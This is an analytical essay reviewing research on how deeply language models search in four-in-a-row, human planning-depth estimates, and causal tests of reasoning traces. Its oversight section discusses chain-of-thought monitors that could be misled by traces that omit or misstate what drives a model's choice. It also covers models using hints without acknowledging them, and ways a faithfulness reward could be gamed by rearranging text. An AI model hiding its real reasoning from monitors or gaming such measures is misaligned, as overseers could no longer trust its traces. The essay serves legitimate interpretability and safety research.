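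Still, breadth could plausibly matter more than depth in this game. The board has 36 squares, and overlooking the one that completes or blocks a line can lose the game immediately. A player that names more squares is more likely to name that one, even if it never considers the opponent's reply.

### The GPT-OSS pair

Comparing different language models can't rule out that a better model both writes more and plays better, without the writing making any difference. Comparing GPT-OSS-120B's games at medium and high effort avoids this problem, because the weights and training were the same and only the amount of reasoning differed. At high effort, the model wrote larger trees and won more often.

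Chen and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that search effort drives the gain in performance. It is good evidence that more deliberation helped this model, though it comes from a single pair. Each entrant played 104 games, so each win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

The setting controls how much the model writes, so the comparison doesn't show that "search effort" in particular produces the extra wins. A longer trace can contain more candidates, deeper lines, more careful reading of the board and more checking of earlier conclusions, and the wins could come from any of these. Separating them would require holding the length of the trace constant and varying its content.

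### How psychologists estimated human depth

Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract that language models search less deeply than humans. They compare their figure of 1.78 plies for the models with the 4 to 6 plies reported for humans in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied the same game on the same board.

That figure comes from laboratory experiments and a mobile app. In one experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. In another, 30 people played computer opponents for a total of three and a half hours over five sessions. The app's makers supplied nearly 11 million games by 1.2 million users, and van Opheusden and colleagues analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had each played at least 100 games.

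Nobody in these experiments wrote down a tree. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead built a program that chooses moves by searching, and adjusted it until it played as much like each participant as possible. The program scores a position with a heuristic value that counts patterns, such as two or three pieces in an open line, and gives credit for pieces near the centre. It then builds a tree in rounds:

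1. It follows the line of best moves for both sides, according to its current scores, to the end of that line.
2. It adds every legal move from there, scores the resulting positions, and discards moves that score much worse than the best one.
3. It passes the new scores up the tree by minimax backup.
4. It stops with a fixed probability, or else starts another round.

In the paper's illustration, black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The program expands the better one and finds three white replies, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to black. White would choose the reply that is worst for black, so the candidate's value drops from 2.3 to 0.3. The other candidate, at 1.8, now looks better, so the program expands it next.

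The program is also designed to make mistakes. It ignores some patterns at random to represent lapses of attention, adds random noise to its scores, and occasionally plays a random move. It has ten adjustable parameters in all. For each participant, van Opheusden and colleagues looked for the values that best predicted that person's moves.

Planning depth is then the length of the line of best moves in the trees that the fitted program builds. It depends heavily on the stopping probability, because more rounds allow longer lines. A program with a one-in-fifty chance of stopping each round runs about fifty rounds on average. The figure "4 to 6" therefore describes a simulated tree, and how well it reflects a person's planning depends on how closely the program resembles human thinking.

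Some evidence suggests that the resemblance is real. The program predicted 40.8% of moves it had not seen during fitting, far above chance, and versions without tree search did worse. It also predicted behaviour it had not been fitted to. The squares it visited during search matched where ten participants looked on the board (mean correlation 0.535), and branches up to seven moves deep contributed to this match. A version that stops searching early when its choice is unlikely to change predicted how long people took over a move (correlation 0.351). These results would be hard to explain if practised players looked only at the next position.

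### Depth and expertise in people

The laboratory players' estimated depth grew by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply over the five sessions. The app users gained nearly as much between their first and fifth sets of 20 games. The laboratory players also moved faster in later sessions, so their increase in depth did not come from taking more time.

Chen and colleagues summarise such results by saying that deep search is the main driver of human performance, but the human study supports a weaker claim. Its participants gained 90 Elo rating points, and a lead of that size corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 ± 11 of those points to deeper planning and 46 ± 12 to fewer lapses of attention. Given the margins of error, the two contributions are about equal, though fewer lapses of attention may have contributed more.

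In a further experiment, people given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 searched an estimated 0.6 plies deeper, roughly, but did not play any better. By the fitted program's estimates, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search.

Depth and attention may also both depend partly on pattern recognition. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. In a memory experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues found that experienced players were better at reconstructing exactly those patterns that the program uses to score positions. They suggest that sharper recognition lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

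### People playing for the first time

The human players in these estimates had practised the game. The language models in the tournament probably had little four-in-a-row in their training data and do not learn from one match to the next, so first-time players may be a better comparison.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such players with 121 grid games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. In its playing experiment, 302 people played 1,808 matches across 40 of these games and noughts and crosses itself, and no one played the same game more than once.

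They compared three programs as predictors of the 9,892 moves. The "Intuitive Gamer" looks one ply ahead and scores each possible move by how far it advances the program's own line and obstructs the opponent's. The "Expert Gamer" follows van Opheusden and colleagues' approach, searching about five plies deep with a more elaborate heuristic. The third program plays at random. The Intuitive Gamer predicted best. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the moves played was about 1.7 times the Expert Gamer's, and it was the largest component in a mixture of the three for 37 of the 41 games.

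The Expert Gamer has a different heuristic as well as a deeper search, so this comparison alone can't show that depth was the problem. In another experiment, which separates the two better, 238 people judged how a game was likely to end without playing it. The program that best fit their answers simulates only five to seven complete games, choosing each move with one ply of lookahead. Replacing the one-ply search with a deeper one, and changing nothing else, made the fit worse. "Flat" here describes how the simulated players choose their moves, since the games can run to the end.

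The one-ply account fitted best in the early and middle parts of a match. Towards the end, programs with deeper search fitted about as well, perhaps because fewer legal moves were left to consider.

### Do language models search less deeply than people?

Three estimates are now available for players of four-in-a-row or similar games:

| Players | What the figure measures | Plies |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Chen and colleagues) | longest line in the written trace, averaged over turns | 1.00 to 3.48, mean 1.78 |
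| Practised people (van Opheusden and colleagues) | best line in a simulated tree, with parameters fitted to moves | 4 to 6 |
| First-time players (Collins and colleagues) | search depth of the program that best predicts their moves | 1 |

At face value, the language models look further ahead than beginners but less far than practised players. However, the two human figures are hard to reconcile. In the five-session experiment, estimated depth was already around five plies in the first session, when participants had played for half an hour. Perhaps people go from one ply to five that quickly, but it seems at least as likely that the two fitting procedures produce different estimates for similar thinking.

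Van Opheusden and colleagues urge caution about the size of their estimate for human players, 4 to 6 plies, which is deeper than their participants described and deeper than earlier studies found. Noise accumulates along each line, so the program plans the first few moves firmly and the later ones only loosely. It also stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The estimated depth falls under a rule that stops the search when more rounds are unlikely to matter, but how far it falls depends on a threshold that cannot be determined from the moves. Estimated depth still grows with experience across a range of thresholds, so the evidence for that trend is much stronger than the evidence for any particular depth.

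The estimates of human planning depth also differ between two versions of the study. The earlier version, *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), reports estimates of roughly 3.6 to 4.6 plies for the time-limit experiment. The published version reports 4.8 to 5.4 for the same experiment. Both report the same effect of an extra second, but the whole curve is about one ply higher in the published version, a difference of more than half the average written depth of the language models.

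The figure for language models has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out moves that a model evaluates without writing them down. The extractor would assign a depth of one to a player who silently saw that a move loses to an obvious reply and wrote only "no good". The program used for human players scores every legal move at each node it expands, and its tree keeps all the moves that score close enough to the best one.

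Chen and colleagues measured the longest line in each tree, whereas the human figure is for the best line, which may be shorter. This difference favours their claim, because measuring the best line in the models' trees could lower the figure of 1.78 but not raise it.

The two groups also faced different positions. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes problems that required from one to eight steps of planning. At each level, the planner that best matched people's first attempts had the minimum depth the problem required. If people adjust so closely to the problem, average depth depends on the positions as much as on the players. Language models playing each other may simply reach positions that call for less lookahead.

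People saw a picture of the board, while the models received it as a line of letters and digits. A person can see an open three at a glance, but a language model has to work out which squares the pieces occupy before it can look for lines. That extra work could partly explain why the models' trees are shallower.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that the two kinds of tree come from different procedures, and write that readers should keep this in mind. The traces do show that these models write few plies, and the human study gives good reason to believe that practised players look beyond the next position. But the difference between 1.78 and 4 to 6 has no clear meaning, since nobody knows what either method would return for the other group.

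### What a fair comparison would need

One way to compare people's spoken depth with the models' written depth is to have people think aloud while they play, then run the transcripts through the same extractor under the same rules. Psychologists have long used verbal reports to study chess players. The spoken depth would probably be well below 4 to 6 plies, given what van Opheusden and colleagues' participants reported about their own planning. But speech is slow and people leave out what seems obvious, so the spoken record would be incomplete, as the written one is.

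The other option is to fit the human program to the language models' moves and ignore the traces. Chen and colleagues use the program's heuristic to predict moves, but they apply it to the extracted trees and do not infer hidden ones. They have published the raw game logs, which provide the data for such a fit. The 14 entrants produced an average of about 690 traces each, compared with about 137 moves per person in the human-against-human experiment. Since the method needs only moves, it could include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other entrants whose full traces are unavailable.

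Fitting the program to a language model would also test the program itself. Suppose it assigns a depth of five to a model that writes fewer than two plies. Either the model looks ahead without writing it down, or the program returns about five for almost any competent player. In either case, the present gap between models and people would mostly come from the method. Fitting the program to artificial players that search exactly one or two plies would help to decide between these explanations. If the program instead assigned the language model a depth near two, the claim that people search more deeply would have much stronger support.

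Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for judgements about whole games. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, they asked language models how the same 121 games were likely to end and compared the answers with those of people and game-playing programs. The answers of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, resembled those of the one-ply Intuitive Gamer. GPT-5's answers were closer to those of a program that searches far more extensively. They were also closer than people's answers to the outcomes under perfect play.

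Different methods can produce similar answers, so similar answers do not show that GPT-5 searches more deeply than a human beginner. The traces of o3 and GPT-5 are hidden, but those of DeepSeek R1 are open. In R1's traces, Collins and colleagues found that the model simulated play relatively seldom. It more often reasoned by analogy with known games or tried to calculate the expected result directly. Search depth inferred from a fit to moves could be wrong for the same reason, since different methods can also produce similar moves. Such a fit would be most useful for models with open traces, where a researcher could check the inferred depth against the written depth on the same turn.

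## Removing passages from the reasoning and asking for the move again

Chen and colleagues scored the positions in the extracted trees with the heuristic from the human study, and found that a myopic model of choice predicts the entrants' moves better than a full-tree model does. But an entrant might have played the same moves whatever its trace contained. To test whether the text influenced the moves, they deleted passages from the traces of three entrants and had each entrant choose its move again from what was left. If the move changes when a passage is missing, the passage had some influence on it.

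Removing all the analysis of a model's chosen move often changed its choice, but removing only the deeper part hardly ever did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each candidate move drives the choice. The deletions are good evidence of how the deeper analysis affects the choice once the reasoning is complete, but much weaker evidence of how it affected the model while it was still writing.

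### Cutting the traces

Chen and colleagues split each trace at its blank lines and had Claude Opus 4.7 label every paragraph with its role, such as describing the board, analysing a candidate, comparing several candidates or confirming the final choice. Claude also identified the candidate whose branch the paragraph belongs to and listed every future move the paragraph simulates, with its depth. It left out squares mentioned only because they already held a piece.

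The invented noughts-and-crosses trace, shortened and broken into paragraphs, would get labels roughly like these:

| No. | Paragraph | Role | Branch | Depths simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have the centre, they have 1 and 9. | board description | none | none |
| 2 | What about the corner, 3? | start of a branch | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | They have to play 7, and then they threaten both 4 and 8, so I lose. | analysis | 3 | 2 and 4 |
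| 4 | What about the edge, 2? | start of a branch | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | They would have to block at 8. | analysis | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | If they play 7 instead, I win at 8. | analysis | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 7 | So 2 is safe. | conclusion of a branch | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | I'll play 2. | final decision | none | 1 |

The experiment first takes text out of the trace and then puts some of it back:

1. Delete the final decision (paragraph 8).
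2. Also delete the whole branch of the chosen move (4 to 7).
3. Put back that branch's depth-1 paragraphs (4 and 7).
4. Put back its deeper paragraphs too (5).

According to the appendix, the "deeper paragraphs" that the last step restores are only those that simulate depth-2 moves. Paragraph 6 runs from depth 2 to depth 3, so it remains removed, along with everything else in the trace about depth 3 and beyond.

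As a control, Chen and colleagues made the same edits to the largest branch that the entrant had considered and rejected. In the example, this meant deleting paragraphs 2 and 3 along with the final decision, then putting back paragraph 2.

The entrant then received the position and its own edited trace, and had 64 tokens to give a move. That is enough for a coordinate and a sentence or two, but not for a new search. It answered at temperature 0, where a language model always picks the most probable next token, so there was almost no randomness in its answers.

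### How often the move changed

| Edited trace | Entrant 1 | Entrant 2 | Entrant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the final decision and the chosen branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Control: without the final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
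| Control, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Control, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed 0.0% to 2.1% of moves, depending on the entrant, so the earlier text and the position nearly always determine the move before the entrant announces it. Deleting the chosen branch as well had a large effect, and restoring the depth-1 paragraphs reversed 87% to 94% of that effect.

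After that, restoring the deeper paragraphs makes little difference. The small percentages are nearly all multiples of about 0.41, which suggests that Chen and colleagues tested about 240 turns per entrant. If so, restoring the deeper paragraphs reduced the number of changed moves by one for each of the first two entrants and by five for the third. Even if the deeper text brought back the third entrant's original move on five turns and changed it on none, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The deeper paragraphs could still have an effect of a few percentage points, but not a large one.

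The stronger evidence is in the row above the last step. With the depth-1 paragraphs restored and all of the branch's deeper paragraphs still missing, the entrants played their original move on at least 95% of turns. Restoring text about depth 3 or 4 could have raised that figure by at most five points, so the limited restoration in the last step matters less than it might seem.

An average over all turns can hide an effect that appears on only some of them, though. When the chosen branch contains only the candidate move, restoring the depth-1 paragraphs restores the whole branch, so the move can hardly change. Such branches are common, since most candidates in the annotator's trees have nothing below them. Entrants probably write more about the move they choose, but rates for only the turns with a long line under the chosen move would be a sharper test. Rates for turns where the deep lines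 favour one candidate and the next position favours another would also be a sharper test, because only on those turns would a player that uses its search choose a different move from one that doesn't.

### Naming a move and evaluating it

Deleting the chosen branch removes the arguments for the move and can also remove every mention of it. In the example, the trace would then contain a description of the board and a demonstration that the corner loses, and the model would have to answer with a square it had not discussed.

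A player that picks from the options in front of it will change its move if its chosen option is removed and keep it if a rejected option is removed, whether or not it evaluates the options. The models changed their move 32–60% of the time when the chosen branch was removed and about 1% of the time when a rejected branch was removed. This difference shows that they used the text, but not how they used it. Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs puts both the name of the move and the comments on it back into the trace. Chen and colleagues attribute the recovery to the evaluation, but it could equally come from the name.

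A further edit could separate the effect of naming a move from the effect of judging it safe. If the experimenter restored "What about the edge, 2?" without "So 2 is safe", and the entrant returned to its original move just as often, naming the move would be enough to bring it back.

The entrants also kept their move surprisingly often after its whole branch was removed, on 68%, 61% and 40% of turns, respectively. They still had the position, and some threats leave only one sensible block. The description of the board at the start of the trace may also have mentioned the threat. Paragraphs that compare several candidates belong to no single branch in the labelling scheme, so they may have remained in the trace and revealed the choice. Confirmations that Claude failed to recognise may have done the same, a risk noted in the labelling prompt.

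Chen and colleagues write that these results "demonstrate that reasoning traces causally drive move selection". That holds for the turns on which the move changed. For the other turns, the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the remaining text or needed no text at all. Deleting the whole trace and asking for a move would help to answer this and show how much of the game these models can play without writing anything.

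Deep search often helps by ruling out a tempting move, as when the noughts player sees that the corner loses. The control that restored depth-1 paragraphs put the rejected candidate back in the trace without its deeper refutation. The entrants still switched moves on only 2.1%, 0.0% and 1.7% of turns. If only the refutation had kept them from playing the rejected move, they should have switched more often.

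However, that control left the chosen branch untouched, including any statement that the chosen move was good. With "2 is safe" still in the trace, the model has no reason to go back to the corner. The rejected branch may also have kept its verdict, if the trace gave it in a paragraph without deeper moves. To give the deletion the best chance of changing the move, an experimenter would have to remove the refutation and every verdict on either move, so that nothing left in the trace distinguished the two.

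### When the verdict carries the search

The same problem affects the main result. Paragraph 7, "So 2 is safe", names only the candidate, so it counts as a depth-1 paragraph and the third step restores it. But the model could write that paragraph only after checking the opponent's replies, so restoring it gives the model the conclusion of the deep search even though the search itself is still removed.

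When the experimenter deletes the replies a player has worked out and keeps the verdict, a player that based its verdict on those replies will repeat its move. A player that wrote the same trace but judged only the next position will also repeat its move. The experiment would classify both as myopic, although the first one planned.

It helps to distinguish two effects that a passage can have. Its *direct effect* is how much the answer changes when the passage is missing but the rest of the text stays as it is. Its *total effect* also includes the influence that runs through the later text, which might have come out differently if the model had never written the passage. Let D be the deep passage, V the text that follows it, and A the move. Then

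p(A | D) = Σ p(V | D) × p(A | D, V),

where the sum runs over everything the model might have written after D. Deleting D from a finished trace changes only the last factor, because V stays as the model wrote it when D was there. To measure the total effect, the experimenter must let V change too.

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose that a model has a tempting move that loses to a hidden reply. If it writes out the reply, it goes on to write "this loses" 90% of the time, and otherwise only 20% of the time. Once "this loses" is on the page, it plays the move 5% of the time, and without those words 70% of the time. Nothing else matters to it. Its chance of playing the losing move is then

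- with the deep line: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.115
- without the deep line: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.570

Writing out the opponent's reply has a total effect of 45.5 percentage points on how often the model avoids a blunder. Deleting the reply from a finished trace has no direct effect, because the verdict, or its absence, remains in the trace.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for four-in-a-row. There is some reason to doubt that the total effect is nearly this large. If the entrants had regularly based their verdicts on the deep lines and their moves on the verdicts, the backed-up values should have predicted the moves well, but they predicted them worse than the myopic scores did. This comparison of predictions can therefore detect some of the influence that the deletions miss, although both tests could miss a model that used its deep lines in some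 way other than minimax.

### Letting the model write on

To measure a passage's total effect, the researcher instead deletes the passage and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point to a new answer many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Thought Anchors* and compared the results with those of a quicker method that forces an immediate answer.

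They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

For the quick method, they interrupted the trace after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. A sentence counts as important if the distribution of answers just after it differs from the distribution just before it. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different.

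In the resampling method, the model completed the trace 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. The model often replaces a missing sentence with one that means the same, which would make even a vital sentence look unimportant. Completions were therefore kept only if the replacement had a clearly different meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences numerically.

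Calculations had the largest effect when measured with forced answers, but they mattered less with resampling. The sentences that mattered most with resampling set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step.

One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows how this can happen. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first works toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Suppose the model writes that it should check by converting the number another way. That sentence contains no part of the answer, and a model that has to answer immediately after it will probably still give 20. A model that continues writing may do the conversion and get 19. The quick method then attributes the new answer to the calculation, although the calculation was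 almost bound to follow once the model had decided to convert the number.

Chen and colleagues delete a passage from the middle of a trace instead of cutting the trace off there, so their method differs slightly from both of these. Like them, it forces the model to answer, so it cannot detect any effect a passage has through later text.

It isn't obvious in which direction resampling would change the four-in-a-row result. Working out a line of play resembles a calculation, and its total effect may also be small if the result is predictable from the preceding text. Finding an unexpected refutation is more like a moment of doubt, because it makes the model turn to another candidate move, and sentences expressing doubt had large total effects in mathematics.

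Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects without changing the text. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Across pairs of sentences, these direct effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the effects from resampling, and of 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The researchers consider these correlations substantial, given the noise and because the methods measure partly different things. Still, correlations of this size mean that a sentence's direct effect is a poor guide to its total effect, at least in 20 traces from one fairly small model.

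Even resampling can understate a passage's effect. If a refutation is deleted and the model continues writing, it may find the refutation again a few sentences later and choose the same move because of it. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning "requires resampling", and proposes resampling repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. In a game, this would measure how hard it is to stop the model from finding a line. If the model keeps returning to the same line, a single deletion is weak evidence about whether it needs that line.

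Applied to four-in-a-row, the procedure could look like this:

1. Cut the trace at the point where the entrant has named a candidate but not yet considered a reply.
2. Let the entrant write on, say 100 times, until it gives a move.
3. Extract a tree from each continuation and record whether it looks beyond the candidate, and what it finds there.
4. Compare how often the entrant plays the candidate after finding a refutation, after finding none, and after not looking.

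If the entrant abandons the candidate far more often after finding a refutation, deep text influences the choice, whether or not a verdict comes in between. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter doesn't control when the model looks deeper, and it may do so in continuations where it was already likely to abandon the candidate. An experimenter could reduce this problem by inserting the refutation into a random half of the continuations and a false reassurance into the other half. But a model may react differently to sentences it would not have written, so it would be best to use both methods.

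Making one cut on each of 240 turns and sampling 100 continuations per cut requires 24,000 continuations per entrant, which is manageable. Bogdan and colleagues' traces contain about 2,900 sentences, so sampling 100 completions from every sentence would require nearly 290,000.

### Idle text and missing reasons

Researchers call a trace *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it contains text that had no influence on the answer, or because it leaves out something that did. Deleting passages from the four-in-a-row traces can reveal the first problem but not the second, because researchers can't delete a reason that the model never wrote.

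*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) includes early tests for idle text. In one test, the researchers cut the trace short and forced an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there, which comes closer to measuring a total effect. The answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. The models tested are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but later experiments still use versions of both designs.

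To test whether a trace omits a reason that affected the answer, researchers usually add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. They then look at the cases in which the model switches to C. Since the hint caused the switch, a faithful trace would mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models and found that they often used a hint without acknowledging it. Such a trace could still pass every deletion test if the model wrote a false justification for C and then relied on it.

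In mathematics, researchers have found a closer connection between the written steps and the answer. *KisMATH* (2025) turns the traces for 1,671 problems into graphs of how one expression leads to another, and uses them to decide which parts of a trace to change. In 15 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the question influenced the answer partly through the mathematical expressions in the trace.

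This is compatible with the four-in-a-row result, and the task probably accounts for some of the difference. A multiplication in step six needs the number from step five, so a model that loses the number has to work it out again, but a player can name one of 36 squares without having read any particular line of analysis. A model that ignores its deep lines in four-in-a-row could therefore still depend on every intermediate result in algebra.

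| Test | What the researcher changes | What happens to the later text | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Chen and colleagues) | removes paragraphs from a finished trace | stays as written | influence through a verdict that remains |
| Forced answer (Bogdan and colleagues) | stops the trace after a sentence | never gets written | plans that have yet to produce a result |
| Blocked attention (Bogdan and colleagues) | hides one sentence from later tokens | stays as written | influence through other sentences |
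| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | removes a sentence and what follows | the model writes it anew | content that the model rediscovers |
| Planted hint (Anthropic) | adds a reason to the question | the model writes the whole trace anew | text that has no influence |

### What follows for oversight

Developers and safety researchers read traces to find out what a model intends to do and why. This is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Chen and colleagues warn that if a model can write out a structured search and then decide without using it, a monitor that relies on the trace alone may miss what drives the behaviour.

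The experiment supports a narrower warning than that. The text about the chosen candidate often determined the move, and a monitor that read only the depth-1 paragraphs could have identified the options the entrant was weighing. But a monitor would be wrong to treat the deeper lines as the reason for the choice. It might report that the entrant played (2,4) because it foresaw a win three plies later, when the entrant would have played (2,4) anyway. This is a minor problem for a monitor that looks for dangerous options under consideration, but a serious one for a monitor that tries to tell whether a model expected the harm its action caused, because the deeper lines contain those expectations.

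The main reply to such warnings is that whether they apply depends on the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argue that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, which a monitor can then read. They call this opportunity "fragile" because changes in training could remove it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that models have difficulty evading monitors on such tasks. If this is right, reasoning text that doesn't affect the move in a board game is not a major concern, because the model could have picked a reasonable square without it, and the text would be a more reliable record of a complicated harmful plan.

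Four-in-a-row seems to lie between the two cases. GPT-OSS-120B won more games when it wrote more, so the writing helped. But the three models in the deletion experiment still chose the same move on 40% to 68% of turns after all the analysis of that move was deleted. Chen and colleagues could test the reply directly with a simple extension. They could ask for each move with no trace and exclude the turns on which the model plays the same move as before, leaving those on which it needed some of its writing. If the deeper lines mattered only on those turns, the reply would have much more support. If they had no effect even there, a monitor could not assume that a model which needs its trace also uses all of it.

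Even then, the trace would be necessary as a whole, but some parts of it might not be. A model's answer can depend on the first half of the text and not on the second, even if both halves look equally serious. Studies that read answers from a model's hidden states before the trace ends raise the same possibility. A monitor with access to the model could test the passages that its own assessment relies on by deleting or resampling them, at least when a case is important enough to justify the effort. For most proprietary models, only the developer can do this.

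To address the problem, Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models during training for using their deep lookahead as well as for winning. They expect this to improve play and make the traces more faithful and easier to monitor. The proposal requires a way to measure how much a model uses its lookahead, and their deletion test would be a poor measure to train on. A model could raise its score by moving its verdicts into the same paragraphs as its deep lines, so that deleting the lines also deleted the verdicts. Its moves would then depend on those paragraphs, even if it still chose every move by looking one ply ahead. A reward based on resampling would be harder to satisfy this way, because rearranging the text doesn't change whether a newly found refutation leads the model to a different move.

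## Training models on searches whose tree is known

Nobody can check a tree extracted from a reasoning trace against the search behind it, because the trace is the only record. Some researchers avoid this problem by having a conventional search program write the training text. The program's search has a definite tree, and the puzzles are simple enough for software to check every line a model later writes in the same style. The models are small and most of the tasks are puzzles for one player, so the results apply only loosely to four-in-a-row. But they help explain why a model might write out deep lines of play and then not use them.

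### Flattening a search into text

The number puzzle Countdown is a more general version of the Game of 24, in which the target can vary. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small case with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, starts with 2×5. That gives 10 immediately but leaves the 3 unused, so the search has to go on:

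```
2, 3, 5 (target 10)
├─ 2×5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
│   ├─ 3+10 = 13    miss
│   └─ 10−3 = 7     miss
├─ 2×3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
│   ├─ 5+6 = 11     miss
│   └─ 6−5 = 1      miss
└─ 2+3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    └─ 5+5 = 10     target
```

The program flattens this tree into text by writing a line whenever it tries an operation, hits a dead end or moves to another node, so the branches appear in the order it searched them. When it goes back to an earlier node, it names that node in a line such as "Moving to Node #0". This format comes from *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

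Reasoning traces in ordinary language usually have no such line. Suppose a model explores a maze and writes:

1. Go up.
2. Go up.
3. Go right. Dead end.
4. Go back and try left.
5. Go up. Exit.

Step 4 could start from the position after step 2, from the position after step 1, or from the entrance. The route to the exit is "up, up, left, up" in the first case, "up, left, up" in the second and "left, up" in the third. The ambiguity disappears if every step names its parent, with 0 for the entrance:

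1. From 0, go up.
2. From 1, go up.
3. From 2, go right. Dead end.
4. From 1, go left.
5. From 4, go up. Exit.

```
0 entrance
└─ 1 up
    ├─ 2 up
    │   └─ 3 right    dead end
    └─ 4 left
        └─ 5 up       exit
```

Following the parents back from step 5 gives the route "up, left, up".

Giving the coordinates of every cell also removes the ambiguity, but it is less convenient because the reader has to work out at every backtrack which earlier cell the search returned to. If a step left ends in column 3, for example, it must have started in column 4, so the reader can look for that cell in the earlier lines.

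### Early models trained on searches

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 Countdown searches flattened into text. Twelve simple programs produced the searches, only 57% of which reached the target. The model still solved 51.27% of new problems, whereas a model trained only on direct solutions to the same problems solved 25.73%. Written search clearly helps here, since it lets the first model make many attempts at each problem instead of one. The comparison doesn't show how that model picks its next step.

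In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a similar model, Searchformer, on text from A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. They then fine-tuned it on shorter searches of its own that still found the best plan. After this, on the Sokoban puzzles for which Searchformer found an optimal plan, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*.

### LinTree: naming the parent of every step

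Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, tested whether a model searches better when the text names each step's parent. They used three puzzles:

- **Blocks World:** rearrange 4 to 10 blocks on three stacks into a given order.
- **Grid navigation:** cross a 10×10 grid in which each cell has a 35% chance of being an obstacle.
- **Sokoban:** push two boxes onto two goal squares. The original levels have four boxes, but searching them can take more than 5,000 steps.

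For each puzzle, a best-first search wrote 20,000 training traces. This kind of search keeps a list of all the positions it could continue from and picks the one with the best heuristic value. On the grid, that value is the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. Each continuation is called an *expansion*. Kang and colleagues wrote the same searches in two formats, without and with a parent pointer:

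```
EXPAND ACT L -> A=(6,5)
EXPAND sid=1 ACT L -> sid=3 A=(6,5)
```

In the trace that contains this step, the search had just reached (5,6). In the first format, a reader has to infer that the leftward step into (6,5) began at (6,6), two expansions earlier. In the second format, `sid=1` identifies that cell. After the search, the model has to extract the final plan from its own trace and write it out.

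Kang and colleagues started from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, and first trained it to imitate the traces. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO on another 20,000 puzzles. GRPO samples several responses to each puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response scored zero unless its trace was valid and its plan correct. Otherwise, with N expansions, it scored

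R = 1 − 0.005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(N−1)).

A search with 10 expansions scores about 0.95, and one with 60 scores about 0.77. A correct response never scores below 0.5, so it always scores higher than an incorrect one.

For comparison, the same language model was trained as a local heuristic, which scores one move in one position without access to the earlier search. An ordinary program stores the tree, carries out the moves and expands the tree wherever the score is best, up to 200 times. The local heuristic was also trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

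| Method | Blocks World: solved / expansions | Navigation: solved / expansions | Sokoban: solved / expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pointers, imitation only | 90.0% / 9.12 | 90.6% / 15.39 | 74.8% / 68.24 |
| Pointers, imitation only | 89.6% / 9.06 | 95.2% / 15.63 | 85.6% / 73.26 |
| No pointers, after reinforcement learning | 97.3% / 8.25 | 94.9% / 14.80 | 85.9% / 63.54 |
| Pointers, after reinforcement learning | 100.0% / 7.31 | 100.0% / 14.28 | 89.6% / 52.82 |
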